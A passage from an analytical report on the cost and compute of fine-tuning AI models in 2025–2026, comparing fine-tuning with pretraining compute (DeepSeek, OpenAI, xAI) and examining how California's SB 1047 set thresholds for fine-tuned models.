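This conversion makes training about twice as expensive as Heim and Koessler's does. Their estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, at $1.80 an hour, implies about 2.6 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. To reach that rate, an H100 would have to run at 72 per cent of its 16-bit peak, or at 36 per cent of its peak in a faster 8-bit format. A developer with the skill to train in 8-bit could plausibly do so, but the slower rate used here is a safer assumption for a firm fine-tuning with standard tools. At the slower rate, the $7 million average in a16z's first survey could have bought about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, half as much as under Heim and Koessler's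 estimate.

### The price of a chip-hour in late 2026

Two dollars an hour is a round figure, close to what a one-year H100 contract cost in early 2025. Most prices in late 2026 are higher, and they vary a good deal. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it. It also reports that the exchange CME Group planned to offer trading in futures on H100 rental prices, subject to regulatory review, partly to give the market a public reference price.

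Measures of H100 rental prices can differ widely even in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two from mid-October. An index of completed rentals at specialist cloud firms was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The two measures cover different samples and periods, so the gap does not measure the discount that customers negotiate. But a firm that budgets from advertised prices could easily overestimate its bill.

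EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the most recent reading, $2.95 on 28 November. It does not name the index it uses, but the figure is reasonably close to the October transaction price. At $2.95, a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a third less than at $2.

The table shows the cost of the two jobs and of the main legal thresholds at both prices, treating each threshold as an amount of training that a firm does itself.

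| Amount of training | FLOP | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 100 million tokens, three passes | 1.4 × 10^19 | 10 | $20 | $30 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, one pass | 4.2 × 10^20 | 295 | $590 | $870 |
| One third of 10^23 (EU, general-purpose models) | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,400 | $47,000 | $69,000 |
| One third of 10^25 (EU, models with systemic risk) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $4.7 million | $6.9 million |
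| 3 × 10^25 (SB 1047, fine-tuned models) | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $42 million | $62 million |
| 10^26 (main US state laws) | 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | $207 million |

A firm would have to repeat the 70-billion-parameter job 79 times, or train the same model on 79 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, to reach the lowest of these thresholds. That is a lot of text for one company to own, but the computation is affordable. A single server with eight H100s, running continuously at 40 per cent of peak, would perform a third of 10^23 FLOP in about four months. It would take 33 years to reach a third of 10^25 and about 1,000 years to reach 10^26.

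### What fine-tuning services charge

Many firms, instead of renting chips, upload their examples to a service that trains the model and charges for each token it processes. In 2025 Together AI, a company that hosts open models, listed full fine-tuning at $0.54 per million tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters and $3.20 for models of 70 to 100 billion. At those prices the 8-billion-parameter job would have cost about $160 and the 70-billion-parameter job $3,200, five to eight times the cost of the chip time at $2 an hour.

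The difference has to cover idle chips, engineering, support and profit. A small firm may still save money by paying it, because two days of an engineer's time to set up rented chips would cost more than the extra $140 on the smaller job. Service prices are also only loosely related to the number of operations. Together AI charged about a tenth less for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, although LoRA takes about a third fewer operations.

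Closed models cost more to fine-tune. In 2025, OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1. At that price, three passes over the smaller dataset, or 300 million tokens, would have cost $7,500, and one pass over a billion tokens would have cost $25,000. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's parameter count, so customers cannot use the formula to calculate how much computation they paid for.

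OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. That would have rented fifty H100s at $2 an hour each, but the price doesn't show how many chips the job used. Services often change their prices, so the 2025 lists indicate only the general level. They do show that an estimate of computation based on a firm's bill for a fine-tuning service can be several times too high.

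### Data, staff and running the model

Uptime Institute writes that organisations customising an existing model do not need to source training data or employ machine learning experts. They do avoid having to collect the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but they still need examples of the task and someone to judge whether the new model is better than the old one.

Good training examples can cost thousands of times more than the computation. Suppose a firm pays specialists $60 an hour to write 10,000 worked answers, and each answer takes 15 minutes. The answers cost $150,000. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, training an 8-billion-parameter model on the full set three times takes one chip-hour, which costs $2 to $3. Even if the specialists only corrected existing answers, at three minutes each, their work would cost $30,000.

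A firm can save most of this money by having a larger model write the examples. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the tokens its staff used cost about $5 per million on average. At that rate, 10 million tokens of examples would cost about $50. A firm would still need people to check the examples, and some AI providers restrict the use of their models' outputs for training.

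Staff costs do not shrink with the size of the job. An engineer who costs an employer $200,000 a year costs nearly $17,000 a month, which would pay for more than 800 runs of the 8-billion-parameter job at $2 an hour. Staff were also the largest cost in ICONIQ's survey, though those budgets cover much work besides fine-tuning.

Few firms get the result they want on the first attempt. They may set the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) too high, find errors in the data, or discover that the model has become worse at things it used to do well. Twenty trial runs would cost about $400 in chip time for the 8-billion-parameter job, a small expense for most companies, and nearly $12,000 for the 70-billion-parameter job. Firms usually test settings on a smaller model or a sample of the data first.

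Testing needs little computation but can take many hours of human work. Generating 1,000 test answers with an 8-billion-parameter model costs a few cents. If a specialist paid $60 an hour then spends five minutes on each answer, the review costs $5,000. The firm may need to repeat the review for each version that looks promising.

Running the finished model is often the largest chip expense. Running one H100 all year costs about $17,500 at $2 an hour, or $26,000 at $2.95, which is more than 800 times the cost of training the 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format needs at least two H100s, so its minimum cost is $35,000 to $52,000 a year. A firm with few users can avoid paying for idle chips by using a hosting service that charges per token, or by sharing one copy of the base model among several adapters. Running a model isn't training, so it adds nothing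 to the operation counts in the table.

Rental terms can also add to the bill. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals run for six months or longer, and that by early 2026 some large providers no longer rented out single servers. A firm that cannot rent chips for just a weekend may have to commit to far more capacity than its job needs. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per chip, a one-year contract for eight H100s costs about $165,000, however much the firm uses them. The chips would perform about 10^23 FLOP if they were training all year, but about 3 × 10^21 if the firm used them only to run the 70-billion-parameter job once a month with an adapter.

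### Why dollars are a poor measure of computation

The average price of renting an H100 for an hour fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to the index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines prices from across the rental market and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. At those prices, with chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $465 million in late 2023 and $197 million in early 2026.

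The type of contract can affect the price as much as the date does. When the composite index stood at $6.62, customers with one-year contracts typically paid between $2.65 and $3.30. So one firm could truthfully have reported twice the cost that another did for training the same model on the same kind of chip in the same month.

Prices have not fallen steadily, either. One-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to the spread of open models and AI agents, which used up spare capacity, and to higher memory prices, which made new servers more expensive and delayed some data centres. It says most people in the industry had expected NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips to make the H100 cheaper. SemiAnalysis helps customers find chips and sells price data, so it has an interest in drawing attention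 to a shortage.

Prices can also change sharply within weeks. The South Korean outlet iNews24 reported that the H100's rental price on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). That would have added about $41 million to the price of 10^26 FLOP. By late November prices may have started to fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The effect on older chips is unclear, because EconoTimes' figures for the week to 28 November show the price of NVIDIA's B300 falling 5.7 per cent but the H100's rising 2.1 per cent.

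Newer chips usually perform more operations per dollar, but they can sometimes perform fewer than older ones. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a peak 16-bit speed about 2.3 times that of the H100, but on 28 November it cost $9.52 an hour, about 3.2 times as much as the H100. At that price, a firm training in 16-bit format at 40 per cent of peak speed would have got about 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar from B200s, about 30 per cent less than from H100s. It might still have chosen B200s for their larger memory or their speed in lower-precision formats.

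API bills are an even worse guide to computation. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rental became more expensive during 2026 while the price of AI tokens plunged. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. Customers used far more AI, yet their spending slowed sharply. A firm's bill could therefore fall in a year when it used more computation.

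As chips get cheaper, more firms can afford to cross a threshold set in FLOP, but firms can also do more training before they cross one set in dollars. At SemiAnalysis' composite prices, $10 million would have bought about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2023 and 5.1 × 10^24 in March 2026.

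## How fine-tuning compute compares with pretraining compute

Most fine-tuning jobs still take well under 1 per cent of the compute that went into pretraining their base model. At companies that build leading models, post-training has accounted for a much larger share of compute since late 2024, when they began to use far more reinforcement learning.

### Ratios before reasoning models

An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning of the full-size model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) The two fine-tuning stages together used 1.8 per cent as much compute as pretraining. They still had a large effect, as people who compared answers preferred those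 of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares the test scores and training compute of three model families from 2021 and 2022 with those of their base models. Flan and Bloomz were fine-tuned to follow instructions on many kinds of task, and Minerva was trained further on mathematics. In all three families, fine-tuning used less than 10 per cent as much compute as the original training. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent.

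Heim and Koessler similarly put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pretraining compute in most cases and, with one exception, at about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. The exception is Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pretraining. A small model may need so little pretraining that even a modest amount of fine-tuning takes more compute, so Swift is a poor guide to large language models.

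### The 2024 case for counting only pretraining

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for counting only pretraining compute. One, based on these ratios, was that fine-tuning used too little compute to change the total much. The other two were that scaling laws covered only pretraining and that there were too many fine-tuned versions to measure.

The argument from size was strong in 2024 because pretraining compute was growing so fast. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year. At that rate, adding 1 per cent to a model's total compute equals less than three days of growth, and adding 14 per cent equals about five weeks. A legislator who left fine-tuning out of the total would therefore make a much smaller error than one who set the threshold a year too late.

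The number of versions was also an obstacle. Pistillo and Villalobos report that by the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Heim and Koessler proposed that developers repeat their safety tests periodically, and whenever a modified version amounted to a new family of models, but not for every minor variation.

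They acknowledged that pretraining might one day matter less to a model's final abilities, but they expected any such change to be gradual. They last revised their paper in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

### What developers of reasoning models have disclosed

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train this ability mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the model may write thousands of tokens for each attempt. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its models to show how the compute used for this training grew.

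The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, a ratio of 0.2 per cent. The chips were NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Between the two stages, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to train the model to handle longer texts. Counting that work as post-training would raise the ratio to 4.7 per cent. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours could hardly have included the compute used to train that model.

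DeepSeek then used V3's base model to build R1, its first widely used reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the work took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5 per cent of V3's pretraining, and cost $294,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Of those hours, 101,000 went into R1-Zero, an experimental model whose outputs DeepSeek used to prepare training examples for R1. Creating the supervised examples took 5,000 hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000, or 1.5 per cent of V3's pretraining. Neither percentage includes DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model.

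Reinforcement learning accounted for nearly all of the increase. The supervised stage used about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts the number of passes at two, which makes 8.6 billion training tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so this stage needed about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.06 per cent of the 3.3 × 10^24 used to pretrain V3.

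By December 2025 the share had grown again. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. It argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers invested too little in post-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields, using large amounts of reinforcement learning for each. It then used their outputs to train a single model, which went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning.

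| DeepSeek model | Disclosed computation | Post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 2,664,000 chip-hours of pretraining and 5,000 of post-training | 0.2% |
| R1, January 2025 | 147,000 chip-hours, starting from V3's base model | 5.5% (1.5% for R1's own training) |
| V3.2, December 2025 | Post-training budget only, as a share of pretraining cost | Over 10% |

DeepSeek doesn't break down the V3.2 figure, so it is less precise than the other two. Before post-training, the company also trained the model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 per cent as many as in V3's original pretraining, to adapt it to a more efficient form of attention. DeepSeek calls this continued pretraining, but an outside firm that did the same to an open model would be fine-tuning it.

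*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model that also relies on many specialists. DeepSeek trained each specialist with supervised examples and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into a single model. It pretrained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. If DeepSeek used the same share of compute for post-training as it did for V3.2, that stage took about 10^24 FLOP or more, roughly a third of the compute used to pretrain V3.

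Published ratios also depend on whether developers count their trial runs. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a total cost of $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour, which implies 1.375 million chip-hours. For supervised fine-tuning, the developers tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The four runs took 2.7 per cent of the total chip-hours, and a single run took 0.7 per cent. The developers say they had to repeat each stage because there is less theory to guide post-training, especially reinforcement learning.

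### Chip time and operations

Most of these disclosures are in chip-hours, but the laws measure compute in operations, and chips perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1's 5.5 per cent of chip-hours becomes 2.8 per cent of operations. The extremes give 0.8 to 7.4 per cent.

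DeepSeek's figures also allow a rare check on an outside estimate. Soon after R1's release, before DeepSeek disclosed the hours, Epoch AI estimated how much computation R1-Zero had needed. The DeepSeek paper indicated about 8,000 training steps and answers of about 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI assumed each step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. That makes about 2.1 trillion tokens. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, the total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

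That estimate was almost certainly too high. In 101,000 GPU-hours at full 16-bit speed, H800s could perform at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At 5 to 20 per cent of that speed, they would perform 1.8 × 10^22 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 to 2.2 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI had warned that the number of questions per step was its biggest source of uncertainty, and its dollar figure for R1 as a whole was lower than its calculation implied. Even so, its compute estimate was probably at least eight times too high. Estimates for companies that publish less deserve more caution, since DeepSeek had published an unusual amount of detail.

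### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI has disclosed little about how much computation its reasoning models need. When it released o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart in which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis covered, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it must refer to reasoning training alone. An early version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but solved about a quarter of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, which a model with so little total training could not have done.

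Epoch AI concluded in that article that reasoning training at OpenAI was probably still smaller than the largest pretraining runs, but not by many orders of magnitude. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up within about a year, and after that it could grow only as fast as total training compute. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was spending little on this stage, but that companies were moving quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

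Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With reasoning techniques, a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In the article's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. A developer using reasoning techniques could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, which would raise post-training from 1 to 10 per cent of the pretraining cost.

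Epoch AI thinks something like this happened with GPT-5, which very probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it. If so, a threshold based on compute would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more capable model, whether or not it counted post-training. Epoch AI based its estimate of a tenfold saving on limited data, and the saving varies from test to test.

For Grok 4, released in July 2025, we have more evidence of a large increase but no reliable ratio. Its developer, xAI, says it ran the reinforcement learning on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company also said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for this stage as Grok 3. A slide at the launch seemed to show as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but it was unclear whether this meant chip time or operations.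 If it meant chip time, reinforcement learning would have used about half as many FLOP as pretraining, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's efficiency ranges.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. It doesn't divide the hours between pretraining and fine-tuning, and it notes that the estimate rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

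These developments weaken Heim and Koessler's case. For leading reasoning models, post-training is no longer too small to matter. A post-training share of 10 per cent is still less than a month's growth at the 2024 rate, so it would affect only models close to a threshold. A share of 100 per cent would be six months' growth. The lack of scaling laws beyond pretraining is also a weaker objection now that researchers have begun to fit them to reinforcement learning. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that these laws are informative but much messier than those for pretraining, and that researchers tend to design them for particular experiments. Measuring the thousands of versions that outside firms make would still be impractical, but a developer can easily record its own post-training.

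### The 14.4 per cent estimate

Pistillo and Villalobos tried to calculate the smallest amount of extra compute that detectably improves a model's general abilities. They wanted to use this threshold to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining.

Their data come from a 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and training text, in which Google DeepMind trained hundreds of language models, including one called Chinchilla. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss in that study has a standard deviation of about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that extra training has helped, they therefore look for a fall in loss of about 2 per cent. They then use a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15:

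compute needed ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer needs 14.4 per cent more compute to reduce the loss by 2 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos round this up to 15 per cent for a proposal about which fine-tuning the law should count.

The main weakness is that none of the data come from fine-tuning. The Chinchilla study compared models that Google DeepMind had trained from scratch. Moving along its curve means making the model larger and training it on a larger amount of general text. A firm that fine-tunes usually keeps the model the same size and trains it on a narrower set of examples, which may improve it at one task and make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such estimates draw on experiments not designed for the purpose.

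The result also depends heavily on measurement noise. The same calculation would give 6.9 per cent more compute if the standard deviation were 0.5 per cent, and 31 per cent more if it were 2 per cent. A more precise experiment would therefore lower the threshold without any change in what fine-tuning can do.

The exponent matters just as much. With the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a 2 per cent fall in loss would take 50 per cent more compute. The calculation also seems to misapply the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.15, which describes only the part of the loss that shrinks as compute grows. The Chinchilla law also includes a fixed loss of 1.69 that no amount of training can remove. For Chinchilla itself, the law predicts a total loss of about 1.94, so the reducible part is about 0.25. Reducing the total by 2 per cent means cutting that part by about 16 per cent,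 which would take roughly three times the original compute rather than 1.144 times.

Regulators would learn little about specific abilities from even a correct calculation, though they may care more about a large gain in one skill than a small gain in all of them. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the result in their summary as a 2 per cent improvement in performance, but the calculation is about loss, which is only loosely related to what a model can do. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 per cent for V3, after further work that took 5.5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose only from 88.5 to 90.8 per cent. This fits Pistillo and Villalobos' view that fine-tuning changes general knowledge less than it changes narrower skills.

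Some of R1's improvement comes from the extra computation it uses to write longer answers, which doesn't count as training. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests without using much more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method called UL2R, which can greatly improve a model's results on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. The 14.4 per cent figure is best read as a rough guess at when extra general-purpose training becomes noticeable, not as a minimum for dangerous or commercially important changes.

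### Which fine-tuning is still a rounding error

For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the ratio is easy to estimate. Each token takes six operations per parameter in both pretraining and full fine-tuning, so the size of the model cancels out:

share of pretraining compute ≈ (tokens in the dataset × passes) ÷ pretraining tokens

Suppose the base model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tuning with three passes over 100 million tokens would add 0.002 per cent to the pretraining compute. To add even 1 per cent, a firm would need 150 billion tokens of text for one pass, or 50 billion for three. Few companies own that much. An adapter reduces the computation further, so supervised fine-tuning on a firm's own documents adds a negligible amount of compute, whatever the size of the model.

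Reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter for each token the model generates, about two-thirds more than pretraining takes per token. Increasing the compute used to train a model by 10 per cent, if it was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, would mean generating about 900 billion tokens, or 90 million answers of 10,000 tokens each.

Published projects from 2026 fall far short of that. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes how to train an AI agent that researches questions and writes reports. The whole project cost about $1,700 and used three A100 chip-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 750 for reinforcement learning. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP in that time. An earlier project with a similar aim cost more than $30,000, so better training data reduced both computation and price.

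*Glasseek* (2026) trained a search agent from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, using 240 chip-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. If the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, which is a high estimate for reinforcement learning, they performed about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That would be 0.3 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens.

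Fine-tuning can produce a large gain with a small share of pretraining compute. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports training a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 338,000 worked examples and then running 200 steps of reinforcement learning. If every example and answer had reached its maximum length, the total would have been about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding attention. That is 0.4 per cent of the compute for a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. Including attention could make the figure several times larger, because the model was allowed up to 160,000 tokens per answer.

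Low ratios can also be misleading when the training examples come from another model. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01 per cent as much compute as pretraining. But Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, and the estimate doesn't include the compute used to develop o3-mini.

A fine-tuning job can be small compared with pretraining and still be large in absolute terms. NVIDIA used 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it built from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This was about 0.4 per cent of the compute Meta used to train the original model, but twice the pretraining compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example.

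Fine-tuning compute is no longer negligible next to pretraining compute when a firm continues pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, or runs reinforcement learning on the scale of the leading laboratories. Much smaller jobs can also matter if the base model is small or had little pretraining. A job of 10^22 FLOP would add 0.1 per cent to the compute of a model that took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, but 13 per cent to that of the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

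## California's SB 1047 and its separate test for fine-tuned models

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill included a separate threshold for fine-tuned models, set in both computing operations and dollars.

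### The test in the final text

The bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a newly trained model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. It covered a fine-tuned model only if three things were true:

1. The firm started from a model that the bill already covered.
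2. The fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.
3. Those operations cost more than $10 million.

Developers would have assessed the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when the work began. Firms that owned their chips would have used the same price as firms that rented them, and neither would have counted the cost of staff or data. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation from 2026. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

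The requirement to start from a covered model excluded nearly every base model. No model had passed 10^26 operations when the legislature debated the bill, and few have since. A firm that fine-tuned a smaller model would have fallen outside the test however much it spent. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, one of the larger fine-tuning projects by an outside firm, would not have met the test for two reasons. Its base model took less than 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and NVIDIA's reinforcement learning took about a two-hundredth of the fine-tuning threshold.

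A firm that crossed the threshold would have had the same duties as the developer of a new model. It would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill required annual independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

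### How the fine-tuning threshold entered the bill

Early versions of the bill had no such threshold. A modified copy of a model counted as a "derivative" however much training another firm had added, and the original developer remained responsible for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this had been the bill's biggest problem. A company that published its model's weights might have been liable for what was really a new model that others had built from them.

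Startups that relied on open models were worried too. As Wu reported in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing weights to limit their liability, leaving small firms that could not afford to train a model from scratch with nothing to build on. Wiener promised that open-source developers would not be liable for versions that others had substantially fine-tuned. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to *Wiener*, a report in the newsletter Transformer.

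Under the 5 June version, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Firms needed to know how much compute their base model had taken to apply this rule, so the bill also required the original developer to provide enough information for the calculation.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead, in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The two rules set the same threshold for a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a base model trained with 10^27, the quarter rule would set it at 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed threshold. The fixed threshold would therefore have become stricter on fine-tuning firms, relative to the quarter rule, as base models grew.

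The committee doubted its own number because fine-tuning can change a model with very little computation. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI advised that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is about one token for every 65 million used in pretraining. The original developer would still have been responsible for the model's safety until someone else added nearly a third of its original compute, and the committee wrote that it was not clear this was possible.

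A change in behaviour is not necessarily a new dangerous ability, so the comparison doesn't show where the threshold should have been. But the committee offered no evidence for 3 × 10^25 in particular. Its solution was to let a regulator revise the thresholds from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

The same amendments closed a loophole in the June text, which exempted derivatives from most duties even if the original model's developer owned them. A developer could have copied its own model to other computers and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee made developers responsible for both their covered models and the derivatives.

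The $10 million condition came last, in amendments that Wiener's side announced on 15 August. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, its senior policy counsel, Calvin, described the condition as permanent protection for open-source work. Anyone who used less than $10 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties, and no agency could change that.

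Calvin also explained that the amendment would count only a firm's own fine-tuning, not the unknown amount that an open model may already have gone through before the firm downloaded it. Several firms could then have split a large job so that each stayed under the threshold, but Calvin expected the common law to prevent this.

The final text does not specify whether repeated jobs by one firm would count together toward the threshold. For jobs of ordinary size, this would not have mattered. A firm that ran the 70-billion-parameter job from the earlier example every week for a year would use about 2.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

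### The dispute over startups

The sponsors presented the bill as a law for very large companies. When the Assembly passed it 49 to 15, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill covered only systems that cost over $100 million to train. Fortune (2024) reported Wiener as saying that it applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, and so exempted most smaller startups. Neither description mentioned the compute thresholds.

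The opponents included OpenAI, the startup investor Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose survey produced the $7 million average. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would burden startups and wrote that it applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was narrowly correct because the bill did not yet include the $10 million condition. However, it already included the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to reach.

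The letter also claimed that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. This misapplied the test, because those models reached the figure through their entire training, whereas the bill counted only operations spent on fine-tuning a model already above 10^26.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The definition of a derivative did include models with quite minor changes, but the duties fell on "developers", and a firm became one only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one above the threshold. The letter argued too that startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, which is a poor guide to the compute cost of any single model.

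The letter's objection about the regulator was stronger. Under the July text, a new state body could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, and nothing in the bill guaranteed that startups would stay below it. The permanent $10 million floor, announced two weeks later, largely answered this objection.

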